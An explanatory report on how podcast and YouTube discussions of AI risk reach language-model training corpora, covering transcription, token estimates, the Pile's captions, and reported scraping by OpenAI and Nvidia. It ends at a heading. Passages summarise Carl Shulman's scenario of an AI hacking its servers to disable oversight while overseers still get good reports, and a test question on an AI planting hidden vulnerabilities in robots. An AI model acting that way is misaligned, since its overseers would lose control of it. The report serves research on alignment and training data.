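# How podcasts and videos about AI risk become training text for language models

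## How speech about AI risk reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, called its training corpus. Most of that writing comes from the web. But much of the public argument about AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI systems cause serious harm or escape human control) takes place in podcast interviews and YouTube videos. A model that trains on text can use these recordings only after a person or a program has transcribed them.

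Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* is a good example of such a recording. Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews, and Shulman researches the consequences of advanced AI. The episode, released on 26 June 2023, lasts three hours and seven minutes and is the second half of a seven-hour conversation. Patel begins by asking how AI systems that do not share human goals could take over. Shulman starts with computer security. He argues that the software that trains, monitors and corrects an AI system runs on computers, so a system that could hack its own servers could disable those controls while its overseers kept receiving good reports. He then discusses bioweapons, paying criminals with stolen cryptocurrency, and automated armies that stop obeying orders.

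### Four routes from one recording

Patel publishes the whole conversation as text on the episode's own page, with the speaker's name and the time at the start of each turn. This is the easiest kind of transcript to collect. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, downloads public web pages and gives the archive away, and most open training corpora start from that archive. The people who build a corpus extract the plain text from each page, apply quality filters (rules or classifiers that decide which documents stay) and remove identical or nearly identical documents (deduplication). These steps remove most pages, so a transcript on an open page may not end up in a corpus.

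The episode is also on YouTube, with its text in captions. Manual captions are timed subtitles that a person wrote or corrected and uploaded with the video. Automatic captions come from YouTube's own speech recognition, which the site has offered since 2009. A collector has to fetch either kind separately from the video's page, as was done for the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. *Mining YouTube* (Kuehne, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) used captions from cooking videos. Of the 36,399 captioned videos that could be downloaded, 5,842 had manual captions and 30,557 had automatic ones. The automatic captions had no punctuation, and YouTube split them into pieces of five to seven seconds without regard to sentence boundaries. These figures are from 2019, and a professional interview show is probably more likely to upload its own captions than someone filming a recipe, so the ratio of about one manual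 to five automatic should not be applied to podcasts.

Captions can also fail to show who is speaking, which is a bigger problem for interviews than for videos with one speaker. The website Glasp displays what appears to be the caption text of an earlier Patel episode, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview with one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. The text has punctuation but no speaker names, and Yudkowsky's "You're welcome" runs into the start of Patel's first question on the same line. Over several hours of argument, this makes it hard to tell the guest's claims from the host's objections.

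Third parties make transcripts too. Metacast, a podcast app, shows its own transcript of the Shulman episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. It opens with a remark about bioweapons, whereas Patel's page starts 47 seconds into the recording with his first question. Somebody probably ran the audio file through speech recognition from the beginning, including the trailer. People also copy existing transcripts. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, posted *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, which reproduces passages from Patel's transcript, including Shulman's estimates of how likely a forcible takeover is. A corpus might therefore contain those estimates even if a filter had removed Patel's page.

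In the remaining route, a company downloads the audio from the podcast's feed or from YouTube and transcribes it with its own speech recognition, so it needs no published text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a widely used speech recogniser called Whisper in 2022 and reportedly used it in this way on YouTube videos. The company can keep the resulting text private.

How good is such text? The standard measure is the word error rate. Compare the transcript with what the speaker actually said, count the substituted words (S), the dropped words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

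WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speech recogniser changed "not" to "now" in Shulman's sentence "These things are not contained in the air gap" (an air gap is a physical separation from the internet), it would make one error in nine words, a rate of 11%, and reverse the meaning. Dropping "the" would give the same error rate but leave the meaning clear. Because the measure gives every word equal weight, a low rate does not guarantee that the transcript preserves the argument. The measure also penalises good editing, since it counts each "um" an editor removes as an error. Human editors make mistakes too. For example, Patel's page spells the same computer scientist's name as both "Yann LeCun" and "Yan LeCun".

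### Where the text enters training

Developers train a language model in stages, and a transcript could enter at any of them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the quantities for a set of small models they trained for research, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. For this stage, Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of general web text from DCLM, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

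Midtraining follows pretraining, is shorter and uses selected, higher-quality text. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for it: 25 billion of long web documents, 24 billion from another open collection and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. They also increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384. Shulman's three-hour interview comes to about 37,000 tokens, so pretraining would split it into about eighteen pieces, most of them with no sign of who was being interviewed or why, while midtraining would split it into two or three.

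Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations for this, followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Raw podcast transcripts have little use at this stage, though a developer could write examples based on one.

### From hours to tokens

Audio is usually measured in hours and text corpora in tokens, so comparing them requires an estimate of speaking rate. *Average Speaking Rate and Words per Minute (Data)*, from the speech-training company VirtualSpeech, cites the National Center for Voice and Speech for a rate of about 150 words a minute in American conversation, and gives its own figure of 150 to 160 for radio hosts and podcasters. *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*, from a Macmillan public-speaking textbook, gives a slightly lower range of 120 to 150 for adults. Neither source carefully measures podcasts.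 As a rough check, one of Shulman's longer answers has 178 words in 76 seconds, or about 140 a minute, though an editor may well have tidied the transcript.

At 150 words a minute an hour of speech has 9,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 12,000 tokens.

| Amount of speech | Words | Tokens | Share of a 550-billion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 9,000 | 12,000 | 0.000002% |
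| The Shulman interview | 28,000 | 37,000 | 0.000007% |
| 1,000 hours | 9 million | 12 million | 0.002% |
| 1 million hours | 9 billion | 12 billion | 2.2% |

Speaking speed changes this only a little. A million hours of speech gives 9.6 billion tokens at 120 words a minute and 12.8 billion at 160.

The corpus in the last column is the one Tice and colleagues used, with pretraining and midtraining combined. It is small by current standards, at what they put as about a quarter of the size of the corpus Meta used for Llama 2, a 2023 model. The larger open models since then have trained on ten trillion tokens or more, and a million hours of speech would make up roughly a tenth of one percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Talk about AI risk can only be a small part of that speech. For illustration, ten thousand hours of it would be 120 million tokens, or about one token in 83,000 of the same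 corpus.

Shares like these understate a source's possible influence, because developers choose what goes into midtraining and can repeat text they value. The same 12 billion tokens would be a tiny share of a large pretraining corpus but almost a quarter of the 50 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used for midtraining. These figures don't show whether any developer has treated podcasts this way.

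### Why the content might matter

The worry about a few million tokens on AI risk is that they teach a model how to behave, as well as facts. Under the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model whose training text describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power becomes somewhat more likely to do the same. The proposed mechanism is that a pretrained model predicts what comes next, so when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it draws on what it learned about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviours it draws on. On this view, Shulman's account of an AI system that appears to behave well while it subverts its servers is one more description of how an AI behaves, and his offering it as a warning may not prevent this effect. There are reasons for doubt, since the quantities are small, later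 post-training is meant to change behaviour, and the same interviews spend a lot of time on how to detect and prevent what they describe. Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models that differed only in their text about AI.

### What an outsider can check

People who discuss training data often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a transcript exists, that it is in a particular dataset, and that a named model was trained on it.

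Anyone can confirm that a published transcript exists, for example by opening Patel's page. A private transcript is harder to confirm, because a company can hold the complete text of the interview without leaving any public trace of it.

One can check whether a transcript is in a dataset by searching for an unusual phrase from the interview, but only if the dataset is open. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has captured, which helps, but filters may have removed a captured page from every corpus built from Common Crawl.

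The hardest claim to establish is that a named model was trained on a particular text, because the developer has to disclose which data went into which run. Some makers of open models do this, but the companies behind the best-known assistants generally do not. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute. An assistant that can recite Shulman's estimate of the chance of a takeover may have learned it from Patel's page, YouTube captions, the forum post or an article that quoted him. Failure to recite it would not show that the text was missing from the training data, because models do not memorise most of what they train on. Outsiders can therefore usually check the first claim, can check the second for open datasets, and can hardly ever check the third for commercial models.

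All three claims hold for one podcast in the work of Tice and colleagues. They found part of a transcript from *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, an American interview podcast, in the midtraining data, and they reproduce it as an example of what their filter for AI-related text removed. The models trained on unfiltered data therefore had this excerpt in their training mix. Most of it is Harbinger advertising his free networking course. His guest, Byron Reese, then says that humans would fight any equally intelligent human-like species until one side lost, and the document ends with a comprehension question about the name of the course.

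The Shulman interview shaped training text indirectly, through a test question. To write test questions about AI behaviour, Tice and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a set of documents on AI safety that included ten transcripts of Patel's podcast and fourteen of another show, the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. The source passages they print include Shulman's remark, 16 minutes into the episode, that people could go on building robots with an AI's help and everything would "appear like it's going well". Claude used this remark to write a question asking an AI whether it would build hidden vulnerabilities into robots so that it could control them later. For each question from these sources, the researchers had other models write an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses badly and 2,815 in which it chooses well. They trained some of their models on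 these documents.

Shulman's words thus influenced the training text of a named model, at two removes. But none of this is evidence that his transcript was in the web text used to pretrain that model. It might have been, and because DCLM is open, someone could check.

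## The Pile's YouTube Subtitles and the open datasets that followed

YouTube Subtitles is the best-documented case of captions becoming training text for language models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made it in 2020 as one of the 22 parts of the Pile, an open corpus for training large models. The method used to build it is public, copies of the data still circulate, and several developers have confirmed that they trained on the Pile. Outsiders can therefore trace a recording further through this dataset than through almost any other, though there is little evidence to follow for recordings about AI risk.

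### How EleutherAI built it

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps, beginning with a list of search terms. The researchers prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with hand-picked queries, discarded unwanted suggestions, and repeated this until the list was long enough. Most of the terms were about educational topics.

A script then searched YouTube for each term and collected the IDs of 1,000 videos. The same video often turns up under several terms, so the team removed duplicates.

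Finally, they downloaded the manual captions for each video, in every language available, using a free library that Jonas Depoix, a software engineer, had written as a university student. The library also fetches automatic captions, according to its current description on the software index Ecosyste.ms, so they probably left those out by choice. Some of the "manual" captions may not have been typed by a person, because YouTube puts any caption file that the uploader supplies in this category, and the library cannot detect how the file was made.

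The news outlet Proof News later found that the list had 495 search terms. The searches could return at most 495,000 videos, and the team ended up with captions for 173,651, or 35% of that maximum. Duplicates and missing captions account for the difference, so at least 35% of the distinct videos they found must have had manual captions. That is more than twice the share among the captioned cooking videos that Kuehne and colleagues collected, of which 16% had manual captions. Videos that rank high in a search for an educational topic seem much more likely to have manual captions.

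If a video had captions in only one language, the document is just those captions, with no title or channel name. If it had several, the team cut each version into one-minute sections, put the versions of each minute together in random order, and wrote the name of the language above each. The training text for a talk with ten sets of captions therefore repeats each minute of the argument ten times, once per language, before the next minute begins. Translated videos also get a lot of weight, since a ten-minute talk with captions in thirty languages adds about as much text as a five-hour interview captioned only in English.

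Gao and colleagues print two random samples of the subtitles. One explains how fat and protein behave in milk. The other is a television report, all in capitals, about people moving to a solar-powered town. Its captions include the reporter's name where he starts to speak, so speaker names can remain in the text if the captioner typed them.

Gao and colleagues mention no quality filter for the captions, though they filtered the Pile's Common Crawl text with a classifier that kept only about 24% of the documents. An interview's captions could therefore be included if they turned up in a search and counted as manual, without passing the classifier that a web page transcript of the same interview had to pass. Proof News found lectures from MIT and Harvard in the caption dataset, along with flat-Earth videos, thousands of examples of profanity, and 146 videos of a talking parrot.

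### Two counts of the same dataset

Gao and colleagues give the size of YouTube Subtitles as 3.73 GiB, or 0.45% of the Pile's text. They repeated the smaller parts of the corpus so that these would have more effect on a model. A model trains on the captions twice, which raises their share of its training text to 0.60%.

Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* gives different figures: 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels, with 489 million words in 5.7 GB. The video counts differ by only 115, but 5.7 GB is well above the other figure of 3.73 GiB (about 4.0 GB), and Proof News does not explain the difference. The file format is one possible cause, because some formats store each Japanese or Arabic character as a six-character code, which takes two or three times as much space as the character itself.

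The number of tokens also depends on the languages. Gao and colleagues measured 0.435 tokens per byte for YouTube Subtitles, which gives 1.7 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, its 489 million words would be only about 650 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. This tokeniser was made for English and splits other scripts into small pieces. The Pile's English film subtitles have only 0.277 tokens per byte, so a good part of YouTube Subtitles must be in other languages.

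### Who trained on it

Proof News published its investigation with *Wired* in July 2024. Its reporters took the video IDs from the dataset and looked up each title and channel through YouTube's developer tool. They then searched companies' research papers and posts for the Pile and found mentions by Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg, Databricks and Anthropic. Apple, for example, had used the Pile for OpenELM, a model it released in April 2024.

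Anthropic and Salesforce confirmed that they had used the Pile. Anthropic's spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, said that it was used in Claude. She called the YouTube part "a very small subset", said that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform and not use of the Pile, and referred questions about possible violations to the Pile's authors. Salesforce said that it had used a publicly available dataset for "academic and research purposes". It had also released the resulting model to the public in 2022, and people had downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Bloomberg, Databricks and EleutherAI did not respond.

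This had not been much of a secret. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post, *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, that the Pile was four years old and widely used, and he thought the creators' reaction was the notable part. None of the creators Proof News interviewed had known that their videos were in the dataset.

Models trained on the Pile were usually trained on its YouTube captions too, but a developer can use only some parts of the dataset. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao as trained on the Pile, and covers models trained on custom selections separately. One of the latter is in a 2021 Anthropic paper by Askell and colleagues. The datasheet names this paper under the Pile's Common Crawl text, court opinions and film subtitles, among others, but names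 no model under YouTube Subtitles. That is weak evidence about Claude, which came out later, and the datasheet's lists are incomplete. Martinez's answer also suggests that Anthropic did use the captions, because a company that had left them out would presumably have said so when a reporter asked about them. Still, Anthropic confirmed only that it used the Pile, which is slightly less than confirming that Claude trained on a given video.

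*The Atlantic* included a similar warning when it published a search tool for YouTube datasets in September 2025. In an editor's note, reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), it reminds users that a company can omit some of a dataset's videos when it trains a model.

More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7%, were no longer on YouTube when Proof News checked. At least one creator had deleted everything they had online. Deleting a video does not delete existing copies of its captions. The Pile is no longer on its official download site, but people still share it elsewhere.

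Gao and colleagues disclosed that YouTube Subtitles was one of five parts of the Pile that did not comply with the host's terms of service and whose authors had no chance to consent. They argued that using these parts did little extra harm, because the datasets were already widely circulated and particular files would be hard to identify in the Pile. The first reason hardly applies to YouTube Subtitles, which EleutherAI made itself. The second failed when Proof News matched the captions to their channels and built a public search tool.

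### How much of it could be about AI risk

Proof News quotes twelve of the 495 search terms, including "Einstein", "quantum chromodynamics", "cake recipe", "Ben Shapiro" and "Nazca lines". None of the twelve is about AI, but the reporters probably chose them for variety, so we can infer little from them about the other 483.

Another way to look for talk about AI risk in the dataset is by channel. In 2020 the likely candidates were Computerphile, a British computer-science channel that had interviewed the AI-safety communicator Robert Miles several times; Miles's own channel; and the podcaster Lex Fridman's long interviews. Proof News mentions none of them in its article, but it names only a couple of dozen of the 48,000 channels. Its search tool accepts any channel name, but Proof News warns that the tool sometimes fails to find channels that are in the dataset, so a blank result would not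 prove that a channel is absent. A search of the full data would settle the question. For now it is not established that YouTube Subtitles contains any of these three channels, or any talk about AI risk at all.

Each search term contributed, on average, about 350 videos and just under a million words. If one term was about AI risk, and all its videos were on topic, they would contain about 1.3 million tokens, or 110 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. The real number of hours would be lower, because the word count includes translations. Even ten such terms would give only 13 million of the Pile's roughly 260 billion tokens. Videos found through other search terms, such as physics or philosophy, could also have discussed AI risk. Still, the Pile very probably has more on the subject in its written parts, which include comments from Hacker News (a discussion site for programmers), philosophy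 papers, and web pages linked on Reddit.

EleutherAI collected the captions in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the dataset cannot include the 2023 interviews with Shulman and Yudkowsky or anything else from the period when AI risk became a regular subject for podcasts. Any discussion of AI risk it does contain comes from a time when speakers were mostly describing systems that did not exist yet.

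Gao and colleagues would not have wanted to remove such material anyway. Their paper discusses the risks of advanced AI, and they argue in it that trying to fix a model's bad output through its training data is "unproductive". They point out that a person can read a racist text without becoming a racist, and they wanted models to gain the same ability to understand harmful content and set it aside. They admitted that the technology could not yet do this. They also did not follow the principle strictly, since they left the US Congressional Record out of the Pile partly because of the amount of extreme racism in it. Tice and colleagues later took nearly the opposite position on text about AI, treating the choice of training data as a way to influence how a model behaves.

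### The successors

Later open collections are much bigger and serve different purposes. Most avoid the problem of consent by taking only videos whose uploaders chose a free licence.

YODAS (YouTube-Oriented Dataset for Audio and Speech) is a series of datasets for training speech recognisers, and it keeps the audio alongside the captions. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) describe the newest version, which has 1.1 million hours in 147 languages, in *YODAS v3*. To find videos, they searched YouTube for the more common words from each language's Wikipedia, favouring recent uploads. They downloaded manual captions where these existed and automatic ones otherwise.

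Chen and colleagues wanted a balance between languages, and English accounts for about 17,000 hours, less than 2% of the total. At 9,000 words an hour, that is about 150 million words of English. The true figure may be higher, because they relied on YouTube's language setting for each video. By that measure, the dataset has about 25,000 hours of Welsh, more than English. Fewer than a million people speak Welsh, so some of these videos are probably in another language, most likely English.

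Video length also matters for anyone interested in podcasts. Almost a quarter of the four million videos last less than a minute, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the popularity of YouTube Shorts. The 1.2 million videos of over ten minutes make up 950,000 of the hours, but many of the longest are recordings of live streams.

YouTube-Commons is intended for language models. Makaryan reports in *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training*, a short notice for the Center for Data Innovation, that the French company Pleias released it with more than two million transcripts and nearly 30 billion words. That averages about 15,000 words per transcript, or 100 minutes of continuous speech. This is implausibly long for a typical YouTube video, so the word count probably includes translations. The training library from Oumi (2025) lists YouTube-Commons as a ready-made pretraining dataset, so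 a developer can add it with very little work, but the listing doesn't show who has used it.

The Common Pile is a 2025 collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Biderman worked on both it and the original Pile. The filtered version of its YouTube part has 998,104 documents and 18.6 GB of text transcribed from Creative Commons videos, according to the Common Pile's page for it. If most of the text is English, at about six bytes a word, this is some 3 billion words, or 340,000 hours of speech.

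| Dataset | Selection of videos | Reported size | Rough amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Subtitles | 495 search terms, manual captions only | 173,651 videos | 489 million words, many languages |
| YODAS v3 | Wikipedia words, Creative Commons only | 1.1 million hours | 10 billion words, about 150 million of them English |
| YouTube-Commons | Free licence | Over 2 million transcripts | Nearly 30 billion words, probably with translations |
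| Common Pile, YouTube part | Creative Commons only | 998,104 documents | About 3 billion words |

The YODAS and Common Pile word counts are estimates based on hours and bytes, so the last column is useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

### What a licence filter lets in

People who upload videos to YouTube choose between two licences. The default, YouTube's standard licence, gives others no general right to copy the video. The other, a Creative Commons licence, lets anyone reuse it, including commercially, if they credit the creator. A collector who searches only for Creative Commons videos will miss any interview whose host kept the default, even if the interview is popular and has good captions.

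Selecting videos by licence probably changes the mix of speakers on AI risk. Podcasts funded by advertising or subscriptions have a reason to keep control of their recordings. Universities, conference organisers and public bodies have less to lose from a free licence, and campaigners who want their arguments to spread may prefer one. Recorded lectures, panels and hearings are therefore probably overrepresented in these datasets, and the well-known long interviews scarce, though this is a guess based on incentives. The licences of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Computerphile and Robert Miles's channel still need to be checked, and they may vary within a channel because uploaders choose a licence for each video.

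The filter also depends on uploaders labelling their videos correctly. A fan might copy twenty minutes of an interview, upload the clip and tick the Creative Commons box without having the right to grant that licence. Any program that relies on the label would then treat the clip as free to use. The Common Pile's maintainers warn about this practice, known as licence laundering, and ask people to report documents with the wrong licence. People often upload clips of popular interviews, so parts of a show could enter a licensed dataset even if its host never released anything under a free licence.

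### Fewer captions written by hand

EleutherAI's method of collecting manual captions might yield much less today. Chen and colleagues found manual captions for only 3.7% of YODAS v3, compared with 20% of the previous version from about three years earlier. If these percentages refer to hours, manual captions covered about 110,000 hours of the older dataset and 41,000 hours of the newer one, although the newer one is twice the size.

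They suggest that automatic captions have become good enough for people to stop writing their own. One of their experiments gives this some support, since the automatic captions do seem to have improved a lot. They trained speech recognisers on the captions in seven languages, each time removing a different share of the worst-matching text. With the old version, training without heavy filtering could fail completely, with error rates above 100% (possible because inserted words count as errors). With the new version, the unfiltered captions gave the best results in every language except English, where light filtering reduced the word error rate only from 15.9% to 15.3%.

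Some of the fall from 20% to 3.7% may come from differences in how the two versions were sampled, and the figures do not show why people write fewer captions. The older version used a shared list of search words that favoured English and other large languages. The newer one spreads its searches across 147 languages, favours recent uploads and includes many very short clips, which few people would caption. It also leaves out every video in the older version. Changes to YouTube's rules may have contributed too. The site once let viewers write and translate captions for channels that allowed it, and by October 2020 the Internet Archive's *YouTube Community Contributions* (2020) described this feature in the past tense. The archive holds viewers' contributions and related caption data for 406,394 videos, found in a scan of over 50 million. That is less than 1%, so the end of the feature can explain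 only a small part of the fall, except perhaps among videos with many translations.

The effect on AI-risk interviews is hard to predict. Professional shows may keep uploading corrected captions, which small channels may never have done. But a collector who accepted only manual captions in 2026 would lose most of YouTube, so newer datasets either accept automatic captions or run speech recognition on the audio. Private companies can run speech recognition on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that the largest private audio collections hold more than 10 million hours, about five times the total of nearly all open collections before YODAS v3.

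## YouTube transcription by OpenAI, Google and other companies

On 6 April 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4, then its best model, on the text. At 9,000 words an hour, the transcripts would contain about eighteen times as many words as the Pile's YouTube Subtitles. OpenAI has never published them, so nobody can look up an interview in them as Proof News did with the Pile. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the companies neither confirmed nor denied the story in their replies.

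### What the unnamed sources described

Confino (2024) retells the account in the *Fortune* article *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a ‘Shakespearean tragedy’*. OpenAI ran short of training data around 2021, about a year before it released ChatGPT, and particularly wanted more human speech. The Ukrainian news site Mezha.Media dates the shortage to the end of 2021. According to ITC.ua, another Ukrainian site, OpenAI had until then trained on data such as computer code from GitHub, databases of chess moves and school assignments from the study site Quizlet. OpenAI discussed transcribing podcasts and audiobooks as well as YouTube videos.

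On this account, OpenAI's researchers made Whisper to transcribe the videos. Some employees pointed out that the plan might break YouTube's rules. A group of staff went ahead anyway because they believed it was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*, the group included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who helped collect the videos.

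Brockman's role has a little independent support, because he is one of six people who wrote the paper that introduced the speech recogniser Whisper. This links him to Whisper but doesn't show which recordings OpenAI transcribed with it. The figure of a million hours comes only from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4's training corpus, so even if the figure is right, we can't work out what share of the corpus was speech.

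### What OpenAI and Google said

OpenAI did not answer Confino's specific questions about YouTube. A spokesperson said it uses "numerous sources including publicly available data and partnerships for nonpublic data". "Publicly available data" could easily include YouTube videos, since anyone can watch them. A few weeks earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether the company's video generator Sora had trained on YouTube, and she said she was not sure. The *Times* story, which people often cite alongside her answer, was about transcripts for GPT-4 and did not discuss Sora.

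Google, which owns YouTube, told Confino that it had "seen unconfirmed reports" about OpenAI and that YouTube's terms prohibit unauthorised scraping or downloading. A few days before the *Times* story, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos, but that it would be a "clear violation" if it had. According to Gizmodo, he said of the terms that "it does not allow for things like transcripts or video bits to be downloaded". On that reading, the terms prohibit downloading captions as well as audio.

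The *Times* also reported that Google had trained its own models on YouTube videos, possibly infringing the copyright of the people who made them. According to its sources, some Google employees knew what OpenAI was doing, but Google kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to its own practice. Google replied that it trains on some YouTube content, under agreements with creators. Confino takes this to mean a few contracts with individual creators.

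Nieman Lab (2025), which covers the news industry, later reported that YouTube's rules let the company train its own AI on uploaded videos but don't give other companies that permission. It cites a CNBC report from earlier in 2025 that Google had used a subset of YouTube's videos to train Gemini, its main family of models, and Veo 3, its video generator. The "agreements" of 2024 may therefore have included the ordinary terms that every uploader accepts, in which case the host of any interview on YouTube has already agreed to such training.

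### How Whisper produces text

Whisper itself is much better documented than its reported use on YouTube. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it to transcribe using 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web. This is a different collection from the million hours in the *Times* story, which Whisper reportedly transcribed for GPT-4.

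About 438,000 of the 680,000 hours were English speech with an English transcript. Another 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and the remaining 125,000 paired non-English speech with an English translation. The team cut the audio into 30-second pieces, matched each piece to its part of the transcript, and trained the model to predict that text from the sound.

Much of the work went into removing bad transcripts. Many transcripts on the web are the output of other speech recognisers, and Radford and colleagues did not want Whisper to learn to imitate them. They removed text that looked machine-made, for example because it was all in capitals, all in lower case or had no commas. (The first rule would also have removed the all-capitals television captions in the Pile, which a person probably typed.) They also removed near-duplicates and checked that the language of the transcript matched the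 speech. After training a first version, they measured its error rate on each data source and inspected the large sources with high rates by hand. Many of these had transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

As a result, Whisper produces sentences with capitals and punctuation, unlike the YouTube captions that Kuehne and colleagues collected in 2019. Its transcripts look much more like ordinary prose, which would make them more attractive as training text and probably helps them pass quality filters. Whisper still makes errors, some of them serious in a technical interview.

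Whisper does not label speakers. Early versions added names because many of the web transcripts used for training included them, but the names were almost always wrong, since half a minute of audio rarely reveals a speaker's name. Radford and colleagues stopped this by training the model a little further on transcripts without names. An interview therefore comes out as one stream of text, unless OpenAI added another program to separate the voices.

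### From transcripts to the videos

Companies that build video generators need the images as well as the words. Some of the evidence about these companies is stronger because it includes their own documents.

In August 2024 the news site 404 Media published *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, an investigation based on leaked emails and Slack messages from the chip maker. It describes a project called Cosmos, for which employees downloaded videos from YouTube, Netflix and other sites. A former employee said the material was for a 3D world generator, self-driving cars and "digital human" products. When staff asked whether it was legal to use YouTube videos and academic datasets, managers replied that they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. Nvidia told 404 Media that it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright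 law".

Willison (2024), summarizing the leak on his blog, notes that most of the data came from YouTube. Nvidia's staff used yt-dlp, a free download program, and kept changing the internet addresses they connected from. TechSpot reports that 20 to 30 rented virtual machines downloaded about 80 years of video a day. That is roughly 700,000 hours, so in a day and a half Nvidia would have downloaded as much as OpenAI reportedly transcribed in total. The comparison with a human lifetime comes from a May 2024 email by Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of research at Nvidia, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia reportedly caught scraping AI data from Netflix and YouTube (again)*. The email may describe what the system could do at full speed, so multiplying the daily figure by the length of the project could overstate the total.

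Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* took video identifiers from datasets that developers share with each other and looked them up on YouTube, much as Proof News had done for the Pile. He found more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Briefly's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies* reports that the videos came from at least 13 datasets. Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025) reports nearly 50,000 videos from TED and at least 33,000 from the BBC.

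Reisner writes on his website that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Runway, ByteDance, Snap and Tencent downloaded millions of videos to train products that compete with YouTubers. The evidence differs a lot between these companies. According to Nieman Lab, Runway compiled one of the datasets specifically to train Gen-3, its commercial video generator. For Meta, Snap, Tencent and ByteDance, some of the evidence consists of research papers in which employees named the dataset they had used, and those experiments are harder to connect to a product. Spokespeople for Nvidia, Meta and Amazon told *The Atlantic* that they considered their training on YouTube videos legitimate.

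*The Atlantic*'s warning that companies can leave out some of a dataset's videos applies to all of these figures. The blog post *The Atlantic Shares Tool to Search YouTube AI Data Sets* (2025) reproduces a second warning from the search page, that companies often use several datasets and so may have trained on a video that is missing from these.

Many of these datasets also differ from YouTube Subtitles in what they contain. Developers who downloaded the Pile got the captions themselves. Two of the main video datasets, HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M, hold only links and timecodes, according to sud.ua's *YouTube-блогери подали колективний позов проти Snap через використання їхніх відео*, a Ukrainian report on a lawsuit against Snap. Deleting a video therefore keeps it from later users of these lists, whereas it did not remove captions from the Pile. Each company that wants the videos must also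 download them itself, and much of the litigation is about that step.

### What changes when a model trains on sound and pictures

Transcription discards most of the data in a recording. Whisper receives sound as 8,000 numbers a second (80 for every hundredth of a second), while someone talking at 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second. The transcript keeps most of what the speaker asserted but loses the tone of voice, the pauses and the differences between voices.

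This loss can matter in a debate. If a host laughs and says "so we're all doomed, then", and the guest sighs before answering "probably not", a transcript turns the joke and the reluctant concession into two plain statements. A model trained on the audio could in principle learn the difference and tell the speakers apart by their voices. It would also avoid errors from a separate transcription step.

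An hour of audio takes developers far more computing to process than an hour of text, and filters designed for documents do not work on sound. Outsiders also cannot search a collection of audio for a phrase without first transcribing it.

Whether a model learns anything about AI risk from a video depends on what the developer trains it to do. A video generator learns mainly what things look like. In an internal Runway spreadsheet, which 404 Media published and Nieman Lab describes, staff noted graphics and demonstrations in the *Wall Street Journal*'s videos and tagged cooking videos from the *New York Times* with "scrambling eggs". These notes suggest that they wanted visual variety, and a three-hour video of two people talking into microphones offers little of it. The complaint against Snap also says that it cut videos into many clips, and a clip of a few seconds is too short to contain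 an argument about how an AI system might escape control. So even if Nvidia or Runway did download an interview about AI risk, their video models probably learned more about what a studio looks like than about AI.

Gemini differs because it is an assistant that works with text, sound and images together. If Google trains it on the speech in YouTube videos, the content of an interview could affect how it answers questions or, if the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is right, how it behaves. It is unclear from the CNBC report whether Google used the soundtrack, the pictures, a transcript or all three. The experiments by Tice and colleagues used only text, so they don't show whether training on a spoken warning affects a model differently from training on a written one.

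### Permission and the law

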